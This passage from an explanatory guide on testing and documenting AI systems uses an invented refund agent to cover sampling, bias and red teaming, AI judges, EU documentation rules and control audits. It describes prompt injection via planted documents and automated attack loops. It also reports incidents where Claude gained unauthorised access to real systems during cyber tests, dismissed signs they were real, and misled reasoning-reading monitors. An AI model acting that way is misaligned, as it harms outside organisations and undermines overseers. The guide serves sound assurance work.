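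This arithmetic applies only to the population that the assessor sampled. At the website's rate of 1 in 500, a sample of 1,000 website conversations would contain two improper refunds on average. The 0.63% bound would be sound for the website but would not apply to the messaging app, where the agent did far worse.

Test conversations that an assessor writes are harder to defend because they are not a random sample. The assessor can match the mix of topics, channels and languages in the logs, but invented customers may still be more polite and coherent than real ones.

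The tests also have to be independent. Suppose an assessor writes 100 scenarios and has a language model reword each one ten times. If the agent handles all ten versions the same way, the 1,000 tests provide about as much information as 100. If the agent then passes every test, the results support only the claim that its failure rate is below 3%.

### Accuracy and robustness

An accuracy test compares the system's output with a known correct answer. A robustness test checks whether the output stays correct when the input varies in ways that shouldn't matter. For the refund agent, the assessor might misspell the product's name or put the order number in the middle of an angry paragraph. In Singapore's pilot, the testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant, removed some values, and added numerical and logical errors.

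Language models can also give different answers to the same input. IMDA therefore advises running at least some tests several times and reporting how much the results vary. The assessor shouldn't count five runs of one conversation as five independent tests, for the reason given above.

A general score can hide a serious error. Changi General Hospital in Singapore tested an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. A standard measure of completeness may give every fact in a report equal weight, but a colonoscopy summary that gets the number of polyps wrong could be useless even if the rest is accurate. Measures with the same name can also check different things. Some "faithfulness" scores check that the source supports the output, while others check only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the refund agent promises payment within two days and the returns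 policy doesn't mention timing, the promise fails the first check but passes the second.

At the hospital, the testing firm Softserve also tested the application's individual steps. It compared the facts the model extracted with a medical expert's version, then checked the recommendation against the one the standard guideline's decision tree would give. Both checks used ordinary scripts and could show which step introduced an error. IMDA recommends tests of this kind even when final answers look fine, because an application can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents.

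### Bias

The simplest bias test compares how often a system favours different groups. Suppose a hiring tool selects 200 of 500 applicants from one group and 84 of 300 from another. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28. The impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. The four-fifths rule of thumb, from American employment guidelines of 1978, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool needs a closer look. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools also uses the impact ratio.

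Impact ratios also have sampling error. For these numbers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.86. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between the groups, but the tool's long-run ratio could still be above 0.80. An assessor who reports only "0.70, fail" leaves out this uncertainty, which the reader needs to know about.

The ratio also doesn't explain the gap. The groups may differ in qualifications, or the tool may penalise something that stands in for group membership, such as a postcode. IMDA calls this comparison parity testing and pairs it with perturbation testing, in which the tester changes one attribute and keeps everything else the same. An assessor could send the refund agent the same complaint in fluent and in halting English and compare how often it refuses each version. This comes closer to isolating the cause, though only for the attributes the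 tester chose to vary.

IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for bias, because each use has its own definition of fairness. In the pilot, the testing firm Fairly calculated impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined for a tool that screens job candidates. The combined groups matter because a tool can look acceptable for women and for each race separately while treating women of one race badly. But these groups are smaller, so their ratios are less certain.

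### Adversarial testing by people and machines

A random sample of ordinary conversations includes few people determined to cheat. In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, the tester tries to make the system fail. People are good at inventing attacks that suit the setting, but automated red teaming can try far more of them. One language model writes an attack, scores the target's reply and revises the attack until something works or the budget runs out.

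Advai, a British testing firm, used both public and tailored tests on CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service in Singapore that checks suspected scams. It started with public attack collections, including 300 samples from one and 100 prompts from another, for a quick look at how the service reacted. Advai then built its own set of 386 human-written prompts, with doctored content and role play suited to WhatsApp misinformation. IMDA reports that the tailored tests were essential to finding weaknesses particular to CheckMate's use.

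In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page or an uploaded file. IMDA suggests testing for this by listing every outside source the application reads, planting harmless-looking documents with hidden instructions, and then making ordinary requests that lead the application to them. For the refund agent, those sources would include customers' photographs and delivery notes.

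The share of attacks that succeed in testing depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they tried, so it doesn't measure how often the system will fail in use. Nobody knows how often real customers will attempt the same attacks. If someone posts a working trick on a discount forum, thousands of people may use it within a week. The report should therefore include what the testers tried, for how long, and how many exchanges it took before an attack succeeded.

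Testers should also check that a system still does its job. When Changi Airport put a public chatbot through the pilot, testers measured false refusals, in which the chatbot declined questions it was meant to answer.

### Agents that act through tools

The refund agent can issue refunds as well as talk to customers, so a transcript is incomplete evidence. The agent might tell a customer that the money is on its way without calling the refund tool, or call the tool twice. The assessor has to compare the conversation with the state of the ledger afterwards. The agent's steps matter too, because it could breach another customer's privacy by opening their order before correctly refusing a refund.

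Guidance for such tests is recent. IMDA's January 2026 guidelines left AI agents for future work, and the agency released a separate kit for testing them on 14 October 2026. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step approach that includes identifying risks, designing tests and analysing results. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that the kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made.

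To run these tests, the assessor needs working copies of the agent's tools. If a fake refund tool always returns "success", the assessor can't see how the agent behaves when a payment times out, which may be when the agent issues the refund twice.

### Who scores the results

Human experts are usually the standard for judging free text, but they are slow and expensive. Many testers therefore use an AI judge, a language model that scores each output against written criteria. Testers in Singapore's pilot used AI judges for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the published counts differ) and used human reviewers about as often.

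IMDA warns that AI judges may prefer longer answers, change their verdicts between runs, and share the faults of the systems they judge. Leigh Bates of PwC writes in the pilot report that a judge from the same model family as the application might favour it, although PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

Evaluators usually check the judge by having people score some of the same cases and measuring how often the two agree. When failures are rare, this simple agreement rate is nearly useless. Suppose a person and an AI judge each score 1,000 conversations and each mark 20 as containing an improper refund, but only 10 conversations are marked by both. They agree on 980 conversations, or 98%, yet the judge missed half of the improper refunds that the person found.

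Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance, using the formula κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Two scorers who each mark 2% of cases at random would agree 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08% of the time. With observed agreement of 98%, κ = (0.98 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is still less useful to an assessor than the judge's two error rates, which are the share of improper refunds it misses and the share of proper refunds it flags.

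A person can check everything the judge flags, so false alarms only waste time. Misses are harder to rule out. If a person rereads 100 conversations that the judge passed and finds nothing wrong, up to about 3% of the passed conversations could still contain an improper refund, which is six times the retailer's ceiling. A small spot check therefore can't show that an AI judge is reliable enough to test a claim about rare failures. For many refunds, the assessor can avoid the problem by using a script to compare the order date and delivery record with the returns policy, and reserving human review for disputes that need judgement.

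Human reviewers disagree too, especially about tone or offensiveness. IMDA recommends simple scales because reviewers apply "harmful or not" more consistently than a score from one to five. Shahul E.S of the testing firm Ragas suggests that reviewers also write down why they failed an answer, which can show whether they disagree about the facts or the criteria.

### What testers found in Singapore

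The Global AI Assurance Pilot provides the most detailed public account of firms doing this work. IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched it in February 2025. Each application had to use at least one language or multimodal model and be live or intended to go live. An outside organisation had to run technical tests on the application itself rather than review the owner's procedures.

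Of the 17 applications, 12 served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. Twelve of the 17 had a person in the loop. Only three used a language model to direct an agent's work, so the pilot produced little experience with systems like the refund agent. Testers simulated unusual situations for ten applications, used application-specific data for nine, ran adversarial attacks on seven, and ran standard benchmarks on five.

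Deciding what to test took much of the time, which left little for running the tests. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris said, "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part." Most testers used a few hundred cases, though two used tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, in 13 of the 17 cases. Even the hospital, which had historical patient records, needed people to add new annotations before testers could use the records in automated tests. Confidentiality, privacy or security constraints affected five cases, and slow or limited access to the application affected another five. Four cases lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application, and in three the testers struggled to get repeatable results. AI Verify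 Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) records that Changi Airport's operator upgraded the chatbot's platform during the test.

The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot can't show how reliable the applications were or whether different testers would have reached the same verdict. It is good evidence of how testers work and the obstacles they face. Participants asked for standards that would make different testers' results comparable, and for accreditation of testing firms.

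The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, is a continuing programme with the same limits. Participants publish their testing methods but not their results, and they should not expect regulatory certainty from taking part, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). The Edge Singapore reported that the pilot and sandbox together had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by 2026.

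Singapore acted on both the participants' requests in 2026. In April, Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, announced that the country had proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. In May, the AI Verify Foundation announced an accreditation programme for testing firms. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, said it would launch by the third quarter. The programme was one of the three initiatives that IMDA presented in October, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

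### Where tests break

A test can measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and adds that it is hard to predict how people will use a system. Testers can check a score by reading the failures, since a very low score is sometimes caused by errors from the AI judge, and a high one can hide a few disastrous errors. IMDA gives the example of an application that passes its threshold with 99% accuracy, but whose remaining 1% of answers are dangerous. IMDA lets testers tighten or relax a threshold after seeing such cases, but only with evidence and a written record.

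Test cases can also leak into training. A model that has seen the questions and answers of a public benchmark may score well by remembering them. Private tests leak more slowly, but once the retailer's engineers have used the failed conversations to improve the agent, an assessor who returns next year needs new cases. Comparing the agent's scores on the old and new cases helps show how much of an improvement is real, provided the two sets are equally difficult.

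And a result can go out of date as soon as the vendor updates the model.

A system may also behave differently because it treats its situation as a test. Anthropic encountered a version of this problem in 2026, after some of its cybersecurity tests reached the outside world.

### Tests need safeguards too

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude, its AI model, had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. The tests asked Claude to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, knew this until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic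 had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

That review missed some runs. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had found while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that is investigating all four. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. An assessor could conclude that when a first log search finds no further incidents, the search may only have been too narrow.

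In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. By September it had instead concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. In the most serious case, Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. New monitors that Anthropic later tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed that case because they also accepted that reasoning as true. AI judges can be misled in the same way, so a judge that reads the refund agent's explanation of why a refund was proper should also see the order record.

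Anthropic's follow-up tests also show how hard it is to learn about real behaviour from a simulation. In a replica of the most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real settings, and says its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

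The tests lacked several ordinary precautions. Anthropic listed checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts and network records more thoroughly. It also thought telling the model which systems were off limits might have prevented the incidents. It has since tightened monitoring and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Problems can also arise without misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

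The refund agent is far less dangerous, but a careless test of it could still pay out real money or email real customers. Before starting, the assessor should try to send a small refund from the test copy and confirm that it doesn't reach the bank, instead of trusting a settings page. The engagement letter can name the person who makes that check. Someone with the authority to stop the work should watch the payments ledger during the tests.

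## Documents an assessor can check

A test result is of little use to outsiders who can't find out who produced it, when, and on which version of the system. Suppose the retailer's file contains the line "improper refund rate: 0.27%". An insurer could accept or reject that figure but couldn't check it. A better entry would name the tester, give the date, identify the agent as version 2.3, and link to the 3,000 randomly sampled conversations, eight of which contained an improper refund. An assessor could then reread those eight and rescore some of the other 2,992. These figures, and all those below for the agent, are invented.

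Assessors need to check a file in both directions. They can find false entries by picking an entry and looking for the thing it describes. They can also start with the running system and look for matching entries in the file, which exposes missing entries that a client is less likely to point out.

### The file in the order a firm builds it

Job titles vary, and in a small firm one person may write most of these records.

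| Record | Usual author | Question | Check against the running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Governance or IT staff | Which AI systems does the firm run, and who owns each? | Compare it with vendors' invoices and active access keys |
| Intended use and limits | Product manager | What may the system do, for whom and through which channels? | Ask a test copy for something forbidden, such as a £250 refund |
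| Data records | Data engineers | Where did the data come from, and what did staff change? | Trace a few items back to their source |
| Model or system card | Vendor for the model, retailer for the finished agent | What is the system, how well does it work and where does it fail? | Match the card's version with the one in the live logs |
| Test reports | Testers | Which version passed which test? | Rerun a sample with the saved cases and settings |
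| Risk register | Risk manager | What could go wrong, and who is responsible for preventing it? | Find each listed control in the live settings |
| Change log | Engineers | What changed, when, and who approved it? | Compare it with the software's release history |
| Incident log | Support staff | What went wrong, and what did staff do? | Search complaints and reversed payments for missing incidents |
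| Records of human decisions | Supervisors and managers | Who approved, overrode or accepted something, and why? | Compare the times of approvals with the payments ledger |

An assessor checks the inventory of AI systems first, because an organization can't document a system it doesn't know it has. A vendor invoice that matches no inventory entry often means that a department bought a tool on its own.

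The retailer did not train its model, so its data records cover what it added: the returns policy, the order database, and the past conversations its engineers used to write instructions and tests. The assessor needs the record of those conversations to choose others that the engineers haven't used.

Test reports have to be more specific than people expect. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The number is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a smaller version of the benchmark, as one organisation reported it. A reader who compares it with another model's score on the whole benchmark could draw the wrong conclusion.

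A risk register can list a control that exists but does nothing, so an assessor has to test whether the control works as well as find it in the settings. Records of human decisions have a similar weakness. If a supervisor approved 40 photograph-based refunds in two minutes, all the approvals will be on file, but the supervisor can't have looked carefully at the photographs.

Many firms have no company-wide rules for documentation. Kim and colleagues tried out their framework at a private firm, where a leader told them that no central team set standards, so team leads made up their own.

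### From model cards to system cards

Much of this practice comes from two academic proposals, model cards and datasheets for datasets. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) traces model cards to a 2019 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, and datasheets to a 2021 paper by Gebru and colleagues. A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, test conditions, performance and limitations. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and how people collected it.

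Developers still publish model cards, but a card that covers only the model leaves out the tools, instructions and safeguards that surround it in a product. The largest developers therefore publish system cards, which cover more of the deployed system. Their contents vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared five developers' documents and found that OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised environmental footprint and fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators but give little detail about the evaluators' methods.

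An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a system's models, datasets, licences and other components. It extends the software bill of materials, which security teams use to find every product that contains a vulnerable component. A retailer with ten AI products could use AI bills of materials to find which products depend on a model that the vendor is about to withdraw.

### What the EU requires

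The EU's AI Act makes a file of this kind compulsory for high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must write it before putting the system on the market and then keep it up to date, under the European Commission's *Article 11* text. The minimum contents, from the European Commission's *Annex IV* text, are:

1. A general description, including the intended purpose, the version and its relation to earlier versions, and every form in which the provider supplies the system.
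2. How the provider developed it: design choices and assumptions, any pre-trained systems from third parties and how the provider modified them, the origin of the data, human oversight, cybersecurity, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
3. How the system is monitored and controlled, with its limits, its accuracy for particular groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes.
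4. Why the performance measures suit this system.
5. The risk management system.
6. Relevant changes over the system's life.
7. The official European standards the provider applied, or what it did instead.
8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements.
9. The plan for monitoring the system after its release.

Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce. The file is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that carry out some of the Act's conformity assessments. An insurer that wanted a copy would probably have to ask for it in a contract.

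The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The date for Annex III systems was originally 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says Annex III covers fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services. A tool that screens job applicants could therefore need an Annex IV file, but the refund agent probably wouldn't. The retailer could still use the list as a free template.

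### Building an assurance case

A reader can have a complete file and still be unsure what it proves. An assurance case sets out the argument that connects the records to a claim. Engineering safety cases are one kind.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The argument is easy to leave out because a test report placed under a claim already looks like proof.

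Suppose the retailer responds to the assessor's earlier finding by referring every photo-based refund to a supervisor. It releases this change as version 2.3 and makes a new claim that the agent grants an improper refund in fewer than 1 in 200 conversations across the website and the messaging app. A short case for the claim might look like this.

| Supporting claim | Reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
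| Reviewers count improper refunds consistently | Two people applying a clear definition should reach the same answer | Written definition; two reviewers' separate scores for 200 conversations |
| In March the rate was below 1 in 200 | A random sample from both channels represents all of that month's conversations | 3,000 conversations with eight improper refunds; 95% upper bound of 0.48% |
| Supervisors saw every photograph-based refund before payment | If every such payment has an earlier approval, staff followed the rule | Payments ledger matched with approval records |
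| **Weak link:** today's agent is the same as March's | If the model, instructions and tools are the same, the rate should be too | The retailer's change log; a vendor's email calling the model "substantially unchanged" |

The claim could be false today even if the first three rows are all sound. The retailer's change log covers its own instructions and tools but not the vendor's model, and Lee and colleagues point out that vendors may update models without notice. The word "substantially" could also mean almost anything. The reasoning in the last row depends on customers behaving as they did in March, which would no longer hold if a new trick spread online.

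Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for something that undermines a claim in this way. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater, with 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers and their own experience. It covers what the problem is, who found it, when and in which version, which part of the system it affects, why it matters, and how to deal with it. For the refund agent, the assessor might record that they found the problem in version 2.3 while reading the vendor's contract. The remedy might be to rerun 500 saved conversations every night and compare the results with March's. The card should also record the remaining risk, which here is that the model could change in a way those 500 conversations don't reveal. Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the cards in two case studies but haven't yet tested them with users.

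Safety cases need a search for defeaters because the people who write them usually want them to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes constructing a case as motivated reasoning, open to confirmation bias and groupthink. A neat diagram of claims and evidence can worsen the problem by making a weak argument look rigorous.

Some cases rely on a comparison instead of a fixed limit. The retailer might argue that the agent is no worse than the staff it replaced. Lee and colleagues note that the existing systems and people used as a baseline were often never formally certified. If nobody counted the staff's improper refunds, the retailer has no figure to compare with the agent's.

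### How complete published documents are

Researchers can mostly study only the documents that developers publish, and internal files may be better. The published ones are poor.

The largest of these studies, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but this was inflated because every file earned full marks for required fields, such as a format version and a serial number, that don't describe how the model behaves. The average for model-card fields was under 20%. About 73% of the files listed a licence and 39% listed a dataset, but only 211 files had a meaningful description of the model. The scoring tool does not check whether the fields it counts are true.

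Mamirov and colleagues read 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes them slow to compare by hand and unreliable to compare with software. Puhlfürß (2025) similarly found in *Model Cards Revisited* that developers emphasise capability and reliability over fairness, explainability and user autonomy.

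Test results are hard to trace as well. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the distinct scores lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

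Agents like the retailer's have even less public documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four agents had a system card of their own. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Fewer studies check whether the documents are accurate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and models' performance in independent use. An assessor should therefore not assume that a complete model card is accurate.

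### Common failures in the file

The most familiar failure is a document that describes only what staff were supposed to do. The retailer's procedure might require a supervisor to review 50 refunds every Friday. The assessor should ask for the last eight reviews, with names and times, and check a few against the ledger. If staff can produce only the procedure, the assessor has no evidence that the reviews took place. Staff may also leave things out deliberately. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an earlier study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

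A business that buys a model can't fully document it alone. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, a product that businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect the underlying model. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a general description that covers details such as the model's tasks, architecture, release date and licence, according to the text of Annex XI published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The retailer still has to run its own tests, and it can negotiate for a fixed model version and notice of updates. If the vendor won't supply a record, the retailer should note that in the file. Copying the vendor's card into the file makes it look as though the retailer has checked it.

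Updates can make accurate documents wrong. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of code-writing models, followed the links in the model cards for Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeQwen1.5 and found that the linked repositories now describe Qwen3 models. In the same study, an AI judge wrongly cited the description of a newer dataset, The Stack v2, as evidence about StarCoder, which was trained on the original Stack. An assessor can avoid such errors by saving a dated copy of every linked page and checking that its version number matches the live system before relying on it.

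### Better systems or more paperwork

Supporters of documentation duties argue that writing things down changes what people do. Lee and colleagues think that a safety case makes developers state their claims, baselines and thresholds, which they can otherwise leave vague. Some evidence also suggests that outside pressure gets companies to disclose more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers out of 100. Its average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Some companies developed internal processes for submitting them.

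In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average score fell back to about 40 across 13 companies, ranging from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. But they also found that some companies were withholding information they had previously published, and that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

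Critics say that firms will produce whatever documents the rules demand and carry on as before. Kim and colleagues worry that companies could use assurance itself for "performative compliance". Good documentation is also expensive, and Mamirov and colleagues note that it can reveal trade secrets. The law firm Cooley warns AI developers that audit reports may expose gaps between their written policies and their practice, and that the findings could become evidence in court. A cautious company might respond by promising less in its written policies.

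Lawmakers have both eased and added requirements. The Commission's Omnibus proposal, in a document from the Council of the EU, said that consultations had revealed difficulties serious enough to jeopardise key parts of the AI Act, and the final amendment brought later dates and simpler forms. Illinois's new law on the most advanced models, which takes effect in 2028, requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year, though it lets developers meet many disclosure duties with existing system or model cards.

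None of these studies measured whether well-documented systems fail less often, so it remains unproven that documentation duties improve systems. The effect probably depends on the document. Annex IV requires a provider to describe every form in which it supplies a system. If the retailer had made a similar list of the channels its agent used, the list would have included the messaging app, and the assessor would have known to test the app from the start. A forty-page description of the agent's architecture would have taken more work to write and would not have revealed the doctored photographs.

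## Risk controls and how they are tested

The retailer's file includes a rule that a supervisor must approve any refund above £200. The rule is a control, a technical measure or procedure meant to prevent, detect or correct a particular failure. An assessor who finds the rule must still find out which failure the retailer had in mind, whether the rule would stop it, and whether staff follow it. All figures for the refund agent below are invented.

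### From a risk to a control

The retailer first describes the harm in enough detail that staff would recognise it. For example, "the agent pays customers who send doctored photographs through the messaging app" gives a cause and a place to intervene, while "AI errors" is too vague to act on.

The retailer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Before the retailer changed its procedures, the agent granted 240 improper refunds a month in the app. If all of these involved doctored photographs and averaged £50, the retailer lost £12,000 a month.

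That average doesn't show how much the retailer could lose in a very bad weekend. If a working trick spread on a discount forum and 1,000 people each claimed £200, the retailer would lose £200,000. Many firms score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, which gives a rare disaster (1 × 5) the same score as a constant minor problem (5 × 1). It is safer to estimate the loss from a very bad weekend separately.

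NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The retailer could avoid this one by refusing photographs, or transfer part of it to an insurer. Instead it mitigates the risk by sending every photograph-based refund to a supervisor. If supervisors stop four in five of the improper refunds, the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls, is 48 improper refunds a month, costing £2,400. These figures are guesses until someone measures the share of improper refunds that supervisors stop.

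Someone then has to be responsible for the control. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a group of American accounting and auditing bodies, recommends a named owner for each AI tool, with the authority to change it and accountability for the results. There should be a limit on how much residual risk the owner can accept, because owners often want to keep their tools running. The retailer might let its head of customer service accept expected losses of up to £1,000 a month and its finance director up to £10,000, with anything larger going to the board. The finance director would then have to sign off the £2,400, preferably with an expiry date.

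The board would be told about the bad weekend and might ask for another control. The agent normally pays out about £6,700 a day (4,000 refunds a month at £50 each). A cap of £10,000 a day would limit a weekend's refunds to £20,000, but some customers with genuine claims would have to wait on busy days.

### Types of control

A preventive control stops a failure before it happens, a detective control finds one that has happened, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage. Controls can also be technical, meaning that software enforces them, or procedural, meaning that people have to follow them.

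| Control | Type | How it works | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Preventive, technical | The refund tool holds any refund above £200 | The agent splits a £380 refund into two of £190 |
| Human approval above £200 | Preventive, procedural | A supervisor checks the order before payment | The supervisor approves by habit |
| Logging | Detective, technical | Software records every conversation, tool call and payment | Nobody reads the log |
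| Alert on unusual patterns | Detective, technical | Staff get a warning when refunds rise well above normal | The fault is already part of "normal" |
| Shutdown procedure | Corrective, procedural | A manager turns off the refund tool and staff take over | Nobody with the authority works on Sundays |

The spending limit should be built into the refund tool as well as written in the model's instructions. If a customer persuades the model to ignore its instructions, which may be possible, the tool will still reject any refund above the limit.

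These controls also depend on each other. No one will know to use the shutdown procedure until an alert or a complaint reaches them, and the alert may not go off if the log leaves out some refunds.

### Would it work, and did it?

Auditors of American public companies test controls under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The standard covers controls over financial reporting, but the same method can be used for AI systems. The auditor tests each control for design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when competent people with the necessary authority follow it. It has operating effectiveness if it runs as designed and the people running it have that competence and authority.

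It makes sense to check a control's design before sampling it, since a control that couldn't work is hardly worth sampling. The usual method is a walkthrough, in which the assessor follows one transaction from start to finish and questions staff at each step. An assessor who follows a £380 refund from the customer's first message to the payments ledger might find that it was split into two payments of £190 and never approved. The limit then fails on design, however carefully supervisors handle the requests they see. The retailer can fix it by applying the £200 limit to the total refunded on each order.

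The PCAOB ranks tests of a control's operating effectiveness from weakest evidence to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. To repeat a refund approval, the assessor uses the order record and the returns policy to decide whether the refund was proper, then compares that decision with the supervisor's.

### Testing 60 refunds

Suppose the retailer has fixed the design, and its agent then issues 1,100 refunds above £200 over six months. The retailer and the assessor agree beforehand that the control is acceptable if at most 10% of these refunds lacked approval. Supervisors approve refunds in a chat channel that has no link to the payments ledger, so the assessor has to look up each approval by hand. (With linked records, a script could check all 1,100 and nobody would need a sample.)

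The assessor draws 60 refunds at random from the ledger rather than the approval log, because a refund that nobody approved wouldn't be in the log. Fifty-seven have an approval dated before the payment, and three have none.

The observed rate is 5%, half the tolerable rate, but a sample of 60 leaves a lot of uncertainty. As in the failure-rate tests, the assessor finds the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate, p, by solving:

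Σ C(60, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

The solution is p ≈ 12.4%, or about 135 of the 1,100 refunds. Since that is above 10%, the control fails the test. The true rate may well be below 10%, but if it were exactly 10%, a sample of 60 would still contain three or fewer exceptions about 13% of the time. The assessor had agreed to accept only a 5% chance of passing a control with that rate.

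A larger sample could have passed with the same observed rate, since six exceptions in 120 would give an upper bound of about 9.6%. But the assessor would have had to choose that sample size at the start, for the same reason as in the failure-rate tests.

The assessor now has to find out why the three approvals are missing. Under the PCAOB's standard, a control can have some exceptions and still be effective, but the auditor must consider how each exception affects the risk and whether to gather more evidence. Suppose all three requests arrived on busy days, nobody answered within 30 minutes, and the software then released the money. The walkthrough missed this design fault because the assessor followed a refund on a quiet day. The assessor can search the tool's log for every request that timed out, which is more informative than another random sample.

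The control would still be deficient even if the retailer showed that all three refunds were proper. Under the standard, the severity of a weakness depends on what could reasonably go wrong and how large the error could be, whether or not a loss has occurred.

The retailer may also point to another control that makes up for this one, such as a weekly finance review. The PCAOB accepts such compensating controls only if they are precise enough to catch an error that matters. A review limited to refunds above £1,000 would miss an improper refund of £250.

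If the retailer changes the software so that unanswered requests stay on hold, the new control has to run for a while before anyone can test it. In the meantime, the assessor reports that the old control failed in the months examined. A claim that "a supervisor approves every refund above £200" would be false, but the separate claim about the rate of improper refunds could still be true because it is based on a direct count.

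### Do people catch errors?

The 57 recorded approvals don't show that anyone looked at the order. Several recent studies have measured how well people check an AI system's work, and most found that they do it poorly.

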